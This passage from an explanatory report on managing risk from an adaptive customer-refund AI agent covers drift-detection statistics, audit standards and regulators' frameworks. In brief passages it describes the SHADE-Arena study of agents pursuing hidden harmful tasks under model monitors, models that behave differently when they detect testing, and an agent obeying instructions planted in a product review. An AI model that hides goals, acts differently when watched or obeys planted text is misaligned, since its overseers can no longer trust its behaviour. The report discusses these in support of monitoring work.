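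A later study, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), used a shuffling test of the kind described above to check whether 31 commercial services were serving the versions of Meta's Llama they advertised. Llama's original weights are public, and eleven of the services gave answers that followed a different pattern from those of the original weights. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% across alterations the researchers made deliberately, so it would miss some real changes. The shop's supplier doesn't publish its weights, so the shop can compare new answers only with those it saved earlier.

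Researchers have also tested language models as monitors of agents. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave agents an ordinary task and a harmful secret one, and had other models look for signs of the secret task in the record. Given one harmless and one harmful record, the best monitor rated the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. Newer models may do better.

Even a good monitor is hard to use when the events it looks for are rare. If 0.5% of refunds are wrongful, and a monitor catches all of them but also flags 5% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for each real one. An employee who reviews these alarms may soon stop reading them carefully.

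### When wrongful refunds double

Suppose the agent issues 8,000 refunds in a thirty-day month and 0.5% are wrongful. Fraudsters usually ask for the maximum of £50, so the shop loses about £2,000 a month, which is within the £3,000 limit. A new version then raises the rate to 1%, and the loss rises to about £4,000 a month, which exceeds the limit.

To find out how many refunds the shop has to check, let *p*₀ be the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of checks is approximately

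*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² ≈ 1,600

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Among 1,600 refunds, employees would expect to find 8 wrongful ones at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. If the shop raises an alarm at 13 wrongful refunds, an exact calculation gives about a 6% chance of a false alarm and an 81% chance of detecting the rise.

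At 50 checks a day, 1,600 checks take 32 days. The shop fine-tunes its model every month, so it replaces the version being tested before the checks are finished. The extra wrongful refunds cost about £67 a day, or £2,100 over the 32 days, and the test still has a one-in-five chance of missing the change.

Monitoring detects larger changes much sooner. Detecting a rise to 2% takes about 280 checks, or six days, and detecting a rise to 5% takes about 60 checks, or two days. On these figures, the shop loses about an extra £1,200 before detection in both cases. This is less than it loses from the rise to 1%, because the smaller fault stays hidden for longer.

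The shop has several ways to improve on 32 days:

| Method | Days to detect a rise to 1% | Extra loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random checks a day | 32 | £2,100 |
| 200 random checks a day | 8 | £530 |
| Every refund in the riskiest tenth (27 a day) | 12 | £800 |
| An automated checker on every refund | 18 | £1,200 |
| New version for a tenth of customers, with every refund checked | 60 | £400 |

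Doubling the number of daily checks halves the time needed to detect the change, but at three minutes each, 200 checks a day take ten hours of work. Checking the refunds most likely to be wrongful takes less work. The third row assumes that a tenth of refunds, such as those near the £50 limit for new accounts, contain half of the wrongful ones. The rate of wrongful refunds in that tenth then rises from 2.5% to 5%, and about 310 checks are enough to detect the rise. The shop should still check some of the other refunds at random, because a fault that affects only long-standing customers wouldn't appear among the new accounts.

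The fourth row optimistically assumes that an automated checker catches 90% of wrongful refunds and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Because of these mistakes, the shop needs about 4,900 refunds instead of 1,600 to detect the change, but the checker can read all of them. The checker's error rates also have to stay steady. If the supplier updates the model behind it and it starts to flag 1.5% of correct refunds, the shop will see a rise in wrongful refunds that didn't happen.

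A staged release takes longer to reveal the fault but limits the damage. If the new version serves a tenth of customers, wrongful refunds accumulate slowly, but reaching 1,600 refunds takes sixty days. The shop would have to fine-tune less often or decide after a month with less certainty.

The other customers stay on the old version, so the shop can make a fairer comparison. If a new fraud spreads in December, it affects both versions, and the shop can see that the fine-tune isn't the cause. But comparing two measured rates requires more data than comparing one measured rate with a known one. With equal numbers from each version, the shop would need about 3,700 refunds from both.

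The CUSUM chart doesn't require the shop to wait for a full batch. At 50 checks a day, it would detect the rise after about 21 days on average, with a false alarm roughly every seven months. A rise to 5% would usually trigger it in two days, so one chart can detect both large and small changes.

These figures assume that employees can tell on the day whether a refund was wrongful. If they have to wait two weeks to see whether the goods come back, every method takes two weeks longer. The delay costs another £930 with a full release and £93 with a staged one.

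If the shop keeps the last approved version ready, after an alarm it can roll back to that version in minutes instead of waiting for the next fine-tune. Rollback doesn't recover the refunds. It also doesn't delete false entries from the agent's memory, so the shop needs a clean copy of the memory too. Rollback won't help if the cause is a new trick that works just as well on the old version.

### Obstacles outside the arithmetic

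Most organisations would struggle with even this simple calculation. NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al.) collects obstacles to monitoring from 87 publications and three workshops held in 2025, and several of these obstacles apply to the shop.

One problem is the lack of a reliable baseline. The calculation assumes the old rate was exactly 0.5%, but the shop had to estimate it. If employees found 5 wrongful refunds among 1,000 before the release, the 95% confidence interval for the old rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The old rate may already have been 1%, in which case there was no rise to detect.

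Records are also kept in different places. The supplier logs what the model received and produced, another company may store the memory, and the payment provider records the refund. An employee has to combine all three to explain one wrongful refund. The shop can make this easier by attaching the same conversation number to every record.

Users' feedback is a biased substitute for labels. Workshop participants warned that pop-up surveys attract mainly unhappy people. Customers who receive refunds they aren't owed have no reason to complain, so the shop might never hear about an agent that had become too generous, though it would quickly hear about one that had become too strict.

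Some models also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them, so good results on replayed conversations don't remove the need to check live ones.

Participants did not agree on how often an organisation should monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report records what practitioners and researchers find difficult but doesn't measure how common each obstacle is. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

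Detecting a change helps little if nobody can respond in time. In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to MeriTalk, participants expected some automated attacks and agent failures to unfold faster than people can react. The NIST report warns that response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

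Incidents are also harder to investigate, because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions and an investigator may be unable to reproduce what happened. ExecutiveGov reports that one of the participants' technical priorities was to record activity in an agent's reasoning and execution, which conventional tools don't capture. For the shop, this means saving the model's input at the time of the refund, including the memory entries, because the memory may change within an hour.

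Those records contain customers' private details, and MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting the sensitive information in it. The shop could keep full records for ninety days and only the amounts and outcomes after that, but it would then lose evidence about any fault that took longer to find.

NIST plans to examine its guidance on log management (SP 800-92) and on incident response. It has set no deadlines, so organisations can't yet rely on either for AI agents.

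If a failure can cause harm before people can respond, the first response has to be automatic. The payment system could suspend automatic refunds whenever the agent pays £50 to more than ten new accounts within an hour. This rule needs no labels and works at night. It would sometimes stop legitimate refunds, such as after a faulty batch of goods, but an employee could restore them in the morning. The rule also wouldn't catch the rise from 0.5% to 1%, which adds fewer than two wrongful refunds a day.

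### Continuous auditing

An organisation with good measurements still needs a rule for what to do with them. The European standards body ETSI provides one in its technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). The specification describes how to check repeatedly whether an AI system meets a set of requirements, which can come from laws, standards, customers or the organisation itself.

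The work starts with translating each requirement into something a program can measure:

1. The organisation collects the requirements that apply to the system.
2. It identifies the relevant qualities, such as accuracy or privacy, and the risks to each.
3. It turns each risk into a measurable requirement, with a metric, a threshold and a frequency.
4. Programs gather evidence from logs, data samples and tests, and compare the results with the thresholds.
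5. The system's conformity status changes if the results no longer meet them.

Assessments take place on planned dates, after events such as significant drift or a security anomaly, and whenever the organisation deploys a new model. The shop would therefore assess the agent at least once a month. If the results miss the thresholds, ETSI requires the organisation to revoke or adjust the conformity status, whereas a conventional audit report usually stays on file until the next audit.

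The specification includes an invented example of a program that forecasts demand for an online retailer. The program's makers measure the PSI every day and set the limit at 0.20. In the first week of August the index reaches 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days, so the program's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and its makers have until 15 August to retrain it. The retrained model then needs its own assessment.

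Another example, closer to the shop's agent, is an assistant that drafts replies for a support team. No more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries may contain personal details. A scan finds 0.3%, so the assistant passes. The example doesn't give the sample size, which determines whether the pass is justified. Three leaks in 1,000 outputs would be consistent with a true rate of almost 0.8%, while thirty in 10,000 would make a rate above 0.5% unlikely. ETSI requires organisations to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, so a proper report should show whether the sample was large enough.

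The specification also covers systems with parts from several companies. One company's assessment can automatically query a supplier's latest results. This would help the shop deal with silent updates if its supplier offered such a connection, but nothing obliges the supplier to do so. ETSI presents the method as a way to support compliance with the EU's AI Act, but acknowledges that the Act doesn't require it.

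ETSI's method has a gap for risk management because it leaves a risk out of the assessment once the organisation has accepted it. ISO/IEC subjects accepted risks to monitoring and review, which an adaptive system needs because its next version may make those risks larger. The shop accepted a loss of £2,000 a month, which then doubled. If it used ETSI's method, it would have to write the £3,000 limit in as a requirement.

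### Withdrawing evidence that a change has outdated

ETSI's cycle produces new results after each deployment, but it doesn't show which of the shop's older findings are still valid. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint from November, proposes a register to track this. Each piece of evidence has an entry with the exact configuration the assessors tested, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. The entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and how strongly it depends on each.

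When a component changes, the register gives one of four results:

| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline but can't support any new decision. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and Srivastava doesn't allow unresolved claims to be treated as safe.

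The shop's evidence that the payment system blocks refunds above £50 doesn't depend on the model, so it remains valid after every fine-tune. The results of the simulated attacks depend critically on the model, so they need a retest after a minor change and become invalid after a major one. The size of the training set is a poor guide to whether a fine-tune is minor or major, as GPT-4o's fine-tuning on insecure code showed. It is safer to treat every fine-tune as major until the new version has passed its tests.

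Srivastava also links the amount of monitoring to the consequences of failure. The paper sorts possible harms into four tiers by how severe they are, how many people they could reach, how well the controls have performed in tests, how current the evidence is, and whether the organisation would notice in time. For the top tier, it suggests a daily check of the signals, a weekly review by a person and a monthly test of the controls, with approvals lasting at most 90 days. This schedule is an example, and organisations have to justify their own.

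For the shop, a leak of customers' addresses would belong in a higher tier than wrongful refunds, even if leaks were much rarer, because the shop can absorb a £50 loss but can't make an address private again. If it allocated its checks by frequency alone, it would use nearly all of them on refunds.

A short formula in the preprint shows why detection isn't enough. Let *d* be the chance that the organisation detects a failure, *t* the chance that it then acts in time, and *c* the chance that its action contains the failure. The share of harm that monitoring prevents is

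*d* × *t* × *c*

If the shop detects 80% of failures, acts in time on 60% of those and contains 90% of the ones it acts on, it prevents about 43% of the harm. Raising detection to 95% would increase this to 51%, while acting in time on 90% would increase it to 65%. The shop should therefore pay for a faster way to switch refunds off before it buys a better detector. The formula holds only if the failures the shop detects are as harmful as those it misses, which would not be true if the detector mostly caught obvious but trivial mistakes.

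The preprint uses an invented refund agent to show how much evidence a strict limit on the failure rate requires. If none of 29 test attempts causes a wrongful refund, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 attempts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The agent has no failures in 60 attempts to exceed its refund limit, and Srivastava accepts this as enough evidence only for a restricted trial with 5% of support requests over 30 days.

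The register's main weakness for an adaptive system is that it doesn't add up very small changes, as Srivastava acknowledges. Each of the 60,000 notes that the shop's agent writes in a month would count as one such change, and a note that seems unrelated to a piece of evidence would have no effect on that evidence. He advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated change. The shop could require a new test after every 10,000 notes, or every five days, but it has no data for choosing that number.

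Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. The preprint states seven hypotheses for others to test, including one about whether organisations can maintain the records at an acceptable cost. A shop with one agent and four or five pieces of evidence could keep the register in a spreadsheet, but a bank with three hundred agents might need to update thousands of entries after its supplier makes a single change. If an entry omits a dependency, the bank could unknowingly keep relying on outdated evidence.

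## What did standards bodies and researchers keep when they applied the stages to AI?

Since 2023, ISO and IEC, NIST and the US bank regulators have published guidance relevant to AI risk. Most of it keeps the usual order of context, assessment, treatment and monitoring, and adds material about AI. This is some evidence that the stages suit AI, but these bodies also had reasons to keep the stages that have little to do with how well they work.

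### ISO and IEC keep the whole process

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), has the same text. ISO/IEC 23894 repeats the clause structure of ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, and adds AI guidance under the matching headings, so readers need both documents. ISO/IEC 27005 draws on the same process, so a security team would recognise every stage, from setting the scope to monitoring and review.

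The AI standard adds more to some of ISO 31000's principles than to others. For the principle that risk management should be integrated into everything an organisation does, and for the next two principles, it has only the sentence "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." It adds more to the principle of including stakeholders, because an AI system can affect people the organisation never dealt with before, and to the principle that risk management should be dynamic, because some AI systems change as they learn.

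Most of the new material on the process itself is about finding risks. Risk identification runs from page 11 to page 14, while monitoring and review fits on page 16 with two other headings. Page counts are a crude measure, but they are consistent with a view of AI as mainly a source of new risks to list. The standard would help the shop's assessors more with adding rows to their table of threats than with deciding how often to test the agent.

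Three annexes cover objectives, sources of AI risk, and how the risk process maps onto an AI system's life cycle. The last is the most useful for an adaptive system because ISO and IEC's life cycle for AI includes continuous validation and re-evaluation after deployment. An organisation that follows the mapping therefore has a point in its plan for reassessing the system.

ISO/IEC also warn that a risk in ISO 31000 can be a deviation for the better or the worse, whereas some other standards define risk only as harm. If a fine-tune might make the shop's agent settle complaints faster, that possibility is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under SP 800-30. A shop that uses both needs to choose one definition before it adds up any scores.

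ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against them. It keeps risk assessment, risk treatment and the Statement of Applicability from ISO/IEC 27001, and adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.

ISO/IEC 27005 counts customers' losses, such as wrongly refused refunds, only if they affect the organisation's own objectives. Under the new assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, assessors have to consider those losses whether or not they affect the organisation's objectives.

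The new standard requires organisations to repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for security risks. Organisations therefore still face the difficulty of deciding which changes are significant, although here an outside auditor may object to their decision.

### NIST regroups the stages and builds on its older documents

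NIST had more freedom when it wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, because it wasn't extending an existing standard clause by clause. It sorted the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk, and runs through the other three.
- Map establishes what the system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong.
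- Measure analyses the risks, using tests, metrics and expert judgement.
- Manage ranks the risks, decides how to respond and plans for what happens after deployment.

The Map function covers most of the preparation step in SP 800-30 and part of identifying risks. Measure replaces likelihood and impact analysis, but has no five-level scales or table for combining scores. Manage includes deciding whether a system should go into service, which SP 800-30 leaves to SP 800-39.

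SP 800-30 puts monitoring in the last step, whereas under the AI framework organisations observe the system in production as part of Measure and plan monitoring and emergency shutdown as part of Manage. The shop's monthly sample of refunds is therefore part of the analysis, just as the simulated attacks are. Version 1.0 of the framework dates from 2023. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would leave the four functions unchanged.

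NIST's more recent security work adds to the older documents without replacing them. The Cyber AI Profile, a draft by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to AI. That framework groups security outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile adds considerations and a proposed priority to each of the framework's subcategories and replaces no existing framework. The profile gives separate considerations and priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

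The profile identifies which familiar tasks matter more for AI. It doesn't contain a new way to estimate a risk, so the shop would still need SP 800-30 or something like it. Wilson Elser's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft defines "AI systems" as any systems that use AI capabilities but doesn't define AI itself. That definition covers both a spam filter that never changes and an agent with a growing memory, so the draft has no separate track for adaptive systems.

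The control overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, go further into detail in a project called COSAiS. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline for the first of them, which covers predictive AI, and described how it would write the series:

1. Take the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning and match them to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Set apart the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming that it follows NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact.
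3. Tailor the controls to the particular use of AI.

This procedure skips from threat events to treatment, leaving out likelihood, level of risk and evaluation, because NIST assumes the organisation already has a process for those. The shop could therefore use an overlay to get a good list of controls without determining whether release 5 is safe enough to deploy.

The outline also shows that NIST expected to change little in the controls themselves. Its summary table lists eleven example controls, including least privilege, baseline configuration and analysing the impact of changes. NIST proposed extra explanation for all eleven and a suggested setting for one, vulnerability scanning, but didn't propose rewording any of the requirements. The eleven are only a sample, and later drafts may differ.

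The added explanation can still matter. Under least privilege, organisations give each user only the access that the job requires. The draft text extends this to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so a model would have its own access rights. The shop's agent already works through a dedicated account, and the overlay would make that ordinary practice.

Both of the outline's examples are adaptive systems. In one, a company uses a model to predict when machines will fail, and updates it with the maintenance the machines turned out to need. In the other, a company uses a model to screen job applicants, and updates it after interviews and hires. The second has a feedback problem like the one with the shop's customer ratings. Applicants whom the model rejects never get an interview, so the company never learns which of them would have done well. A list of controls against attackers wouldn't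 reveal this problem, because no attacker causes it.

Organisations with agents will have to wait longest. NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay by the middle of 2026, followed by the volumes on generative AI, on AI developers and finally on agents. It aimed to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The taxonomy of attacks that the overlays start from is also changing. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft under the same title that focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments close on 18 December. The three-step procedure can accommodate new attacks, but the matching has to be redone for each new edition.

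Witte's draft on enterprise risk also places AI inside an existing process. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announced the draft in October, lists AI beside cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and industrial equipment as areas of technology risk. Managers would describe all these risks in the same financial and reputational terms. This helps a director who has to choose between spending £10,000 on the agent and on the warehouse's fire doors. It also assumes that an estimate of the agent's risk stays accurate for as long as an estimate for the doors.

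### Bank regulators leave generative AI out

In April 2026, by contrast, three US bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI when they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the guidance to those banks, repeats the exclusion in its main text.

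The guidance contains most of the stages under other names. A bank states what a model is for and rates its risk by its complexity and by how much the business depends on it. Someone with enough independence and standing to challenge the developers then validates the model, usually before its first use. Afterwards the bank compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes and monitors the model as products, customers and markets change. The regulators have therefore declined to extend a staged process to the same systems that ISO, IEC and NIST were fitting into a staged process.

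Their exclusion is weaker evidence against the stages than it first appears, because it doesn't separate fixed systems from adaptive ones. The same footnote keeps other AI models in scope, so the guidance covers a fraud detector that a bank retrains every month but not a letter-drafting language model that the bank never updates. If the regulators had doubted that the stages could handle change after deployment, they would have had as much reason to exclude the fraud detector.

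The regulators attributed the exclusion to the pace of the technology as a whole. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also interprets it as a judgement that generative AI was moving too fast for a fixed framework, not as a sign that it needs no governance. Under the guidance, banks use their existing risk management to choose controls for the excluded tools. The regulators also planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

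There may also be a technical reason, though the regulators didn't state it. They define a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". If a credit model gives a group of borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank can count how many of them defaulted after a few years. An agent that writes a letter or moves money produces no estimate to compare with the outcome. The bank can still count its mistakes, as the shop does with wrongful refunds, but someone first has to decide what counts as a mistake.

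US bank examiners began scrutinizing AI without waiting for guidance. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites unnamed sources who said in June that examiners were asking banks about their controls on AI, including "kill switches", and relying on existing frameworks such as model risk management. In September, an association of state bank supervisors issued an AI framework for its own examiners.

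### The OCC returns to the stages

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on 4 November, six and a half months after the exclusion. It gives examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with particular attention to generative and agentic systems. It has sixteen components under six headings. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the headings, and most of them line up with the older stages:

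| OCC heading | What examiners consider | Nearest stage in ISO/IEC 27005 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do, and with which data | Context establishment |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | Risk assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Risk treatment |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Risk ownership and monitoring |
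| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Partly risk treatment |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Monitoring and review |

Examiners aren't supposed to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI, although their boards may set one. The framework is advice to examiners and creates no new requirements. Only the OCC issued it, so it doesn't close the gap for banks that other regulators supervise.

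The main change is in when and how often organisations assess a system. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. Morrison Foerster report that banks may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after material changes, and that they may base how often they validate a system on how fast it changes.

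The OCC's examiners also look at consequences, autonomy and permissions, so they could treat a higher refund limit as a reason to reassess an agent. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority may change its risk even when the model stays the same, which is consistent with the argument for defining the shop's scope by the agent's permissions.

Vendors can also change a bank's risk without the bank doing anything. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes vendors that add AI functions or replace the underlying model after a bank has signed the contract. It recommends contract terms similar to those participants at NIST's May workshop wanted, and also terms on material changes to the AI.

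With the bank regulators included, the changes look like this:

| Document | What it keeps | What it alters | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Every stage of ISO 31000 | Risk identification most, monitoring least | AI risk sources, a life-cycle mapping | First edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment, treatment and review | The list of controls | Assessment of impact on people and society | First edition, 2023 |
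| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Context, analysis, response, monitoring | Grouping into four functions, no scoring scales | The decision whether to deploy | Version 1.0, 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile | All six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework | Priorities | Three areas of focus for AI | Preliminary draft, comments under review in November 2026 |
| COSAiS overlays | The organisation's own risk process | Explanations of controls | Controls matched to attacks on AI | In preparation, completion planned for 2027 |
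| Model-risk guidance for banks | Validation and monitoring of conventional models | Nothing for generative or agentic AI, which it excludes | Nothing for generative or agentic AI | Issued April 2026 |
| OCC framework | Existing areas of supervision | How often and how widely to validate | Tiers based on consequences and autonomy | Issued November 2026 |

### An audit of three AI frameworks

A framework may keep a stage without giving good enough instructions for carrying it out. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a preprint, audits three texts line by line for this problem: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The researchers chose these from sixteen frameworks and worked from May 2023 to May 2024.

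Five researchers read each text separately and noted every "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. They compared notes and discarded any item they couldn't all agree on. Four industry experts then checked the findings. The final list has 136 concerns.

The team measured how well the readers agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values were high, at 0.88 for the NIST framework, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI. If the team calculated them after discarding the disputed items, though, they overstate how well the readers agreed at first.

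The team assigned each concern one of four causes: exposed data, a control that nobody can enforce, a process with missing instructions, or an ambiguous description. They also rated its likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. The risk score combines the two:

risk score = likelihood × severity

They built four measures from these ratings. The first averages the scores across a framework. The second gives the share of the total score that comes from each cause. The third measures exposure to known routes of attack, and the fourth is the percentage of serious concerns that the framework does not adequately address.

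In the preprint's main results, the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. ALTAI had the worst score for exposure to attack, with an index of 0.51. The researchers blame missing instructions in the processes and too little guidance on implementation.

Each percentage is a share of the concerns that the auditors found, so 69.23% doesn't mean that the framework misses 69.23% of the risks to AI systems. A text with ten trivial omissions and no remedy for any of them would score 100%. The two decimal places are also more precise than the ratings justify, because a panel that rated a few concerns differently would have obtained another figure.

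The preprint's figures on causes have a worse problem. It reports an average share of 0.33 for ALTAI and 0.25 for each of the other two frameworks. But the shares for a framework's causes must add up to 1, so the average is always 0.25 for four causes and 0.33 for three, whatever the auditors found. If the researchers averaged this way, the figures reflect only how many causes each framework had, not which ones mattered most.

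Multiplying the ratings can also give very different risks the same score. A likely event with negligible effects scores 4 × 1 = 4, and an unlikely event with catastrophic effects scores 1 × 4 = 4. The researchers based their scoring partly on SP 800-30, so they had the same kind of trouble with categories that the shop's assessors would have. They had in effect applied the estimating stage to documents, which was feasible, but the output was much less reliable than it looked.

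The researchers adapted their method from Stevens and colleagues, who in 2020 found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards that weren't specific to AI. Those issues included vague security requirements and no provision for ongoing monitoring. The two teams used different judges and texts of different lengths, so the later total of 136 isn't meaningfully better than 148. The comparison does suggest that vagueness is a common fault of compliance documents, whether or not they cover AI.

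The three frameworks also weren't meant to serve as security standards, as *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* acknowledges. It criticises organisations that treat them as such and assume that compliance makes a system secure. That criticism is fair, because a shop that completed ALTAI's checklist could have carefully considered fairness and human oversight and still let its agent follow instructions in a stranger's product review.

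The audit did not cover ISO/IEC 27005 or SP 800-30, so it is only indirect evidence about them. Its most relevant finding is how often instructions were missing. An auditor could reasonably count SP 800-30's "significant change" as a missing instruction too, because each organisation defines the term for itself.

### Comparing outcomes

An audit of texts can't show whether organisations that follow the adapted stages suffer less harm. The standards and regulatory frameworks don't show it either, because none of them compares losses between organisations that use the adapted stages and those that don't. A case study in which assessors complete SP 800-30 for a real AI system would help, but mainly to test whether the assessment is feasible. To learn how long the findings stay true, somebody would have to recheck them after several model updates.

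A proper comparison would need many organisations. Suppose 20% of shops that assess their refund agent only once have a serious incident within a year, and repeating the assessment after every update reduces this to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 shops in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If repeated assessments reduced incidents only to 15%, they would need about 900 in each group.

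Researchers would also have to assign the shops at random, because shops that choose to repeat their assessments are probably more careful in other ways, such as setting lower refund limits, and would have fewer incidents anyway. A shop that monitors its agent closely will discover wrongful refunds that a careless shop never notices, so the better-run group could easily appear to have more incidents. The same outside team should therefore check a sample of refunds in both groups.

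A smaller experiment could test the stages more directly. Ten teams of assessors could independently apply SP 800-30 to the same agent. If their lists and ratings differed widely, the estimating stage would be too inconsistent to support comparisons between versions. The researchers could then fine-tune the agent, give it new memory and have the teams mark which of their findings no longer held. Three rounds of changes would give a first measurement of how quickly each stage's results go out of date. This would cost far less than recruiting 400 shops, though it wouldn't show whether anyone had avoided a loss.

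### Fit or convenience

Without such comparisons, the fact that standards bodies kept the stages is not enough to show that the stages suit AI, though it is reasonable evidence. Experts in several organisations considered how AI differs from other technology and still wanted a context, an analysis, a response and some monitoring. If one of the stages had been impossible to carry out on AI, somebody drafting the guidance would probably have noticed. The OCC's change of course is similar evidence, since it first set generative AI aside and later arranged its material for examiners in much the old order.

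But most of these bodies had decided to keep the stages before they began, so their choice is little evidence that the stages work for AI. ISO/IEC mirrored the clauses of ISO 31000 in its AI risk guidance to make the relationship between the two documents explicit. ISO's rules require all its management system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, to share the same basic structure. In its overlays, NIST assumes that a risk process already exists.

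A committee's decision to keep the stages is weak evidence that they fit AI well. Suppose a committee writing an AI supplement to an existing standard would keep the stages 99% of the time if they fitted well and 95% of the time if they fitted badly. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the stages fitted well should raise that to only 51% after learning that the committee kept them. Five such committees would not provide five independent observations, because they borrow from the same documents and often share members.

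NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is stronger evidence that the stages fit AI systems, because NIST could have chosen another structure. If NIST had an 80% chance of keeping most of the old stages when they fit well and a 40% chance when they fit badly, the same observer's confidence in a good fit would rise from 50% to 67%. Even that increase is probably too large, because NIST had written similar frameworks for years and was likely to write another whether or not the stages fit.

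NIST plans to keep its existing incident response guide, SP 800-61, and revise it, although its workshop report warned that conventional response procedures might break down for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the update among the next steps, and MeriTalk reports that NIST will gather a community of practitioners to find the gaps. Revising the guide may well be the right choice, but a standards body's decision to keep a process doesn't show that the process works.

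Convenience still matters because, as Wilson Elser observe, many organisations lack dedicated staff to manage the new risks that AI brings. An organisation that already keeps a risk register can add the agent to it this week, with the same owners and loss limits, whereas a better process designed only for AI might go unread. It will benefit more from repeating a familiar assessment every month that catches half of the agent's serious faults than from starting one that would catch 80% but never finishing it.

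The changes are more informative than what stayed the same, because compatibility did not require them. Several concern the need to keep checking a system after its first assessment. The OCC doubts that validation at one point in time is enough, ETSI revokes a system's conformity status when its results worsen, and NIST presented Vassilev's proof as support for a model of continuous monitoring and updating. The EU's AI Act and the FDA's change plans deal with the related problem of how long an approval lasts. However, none of these bodies has proposed a replacement for comparing a risk with criteria the organisation set beforehand.
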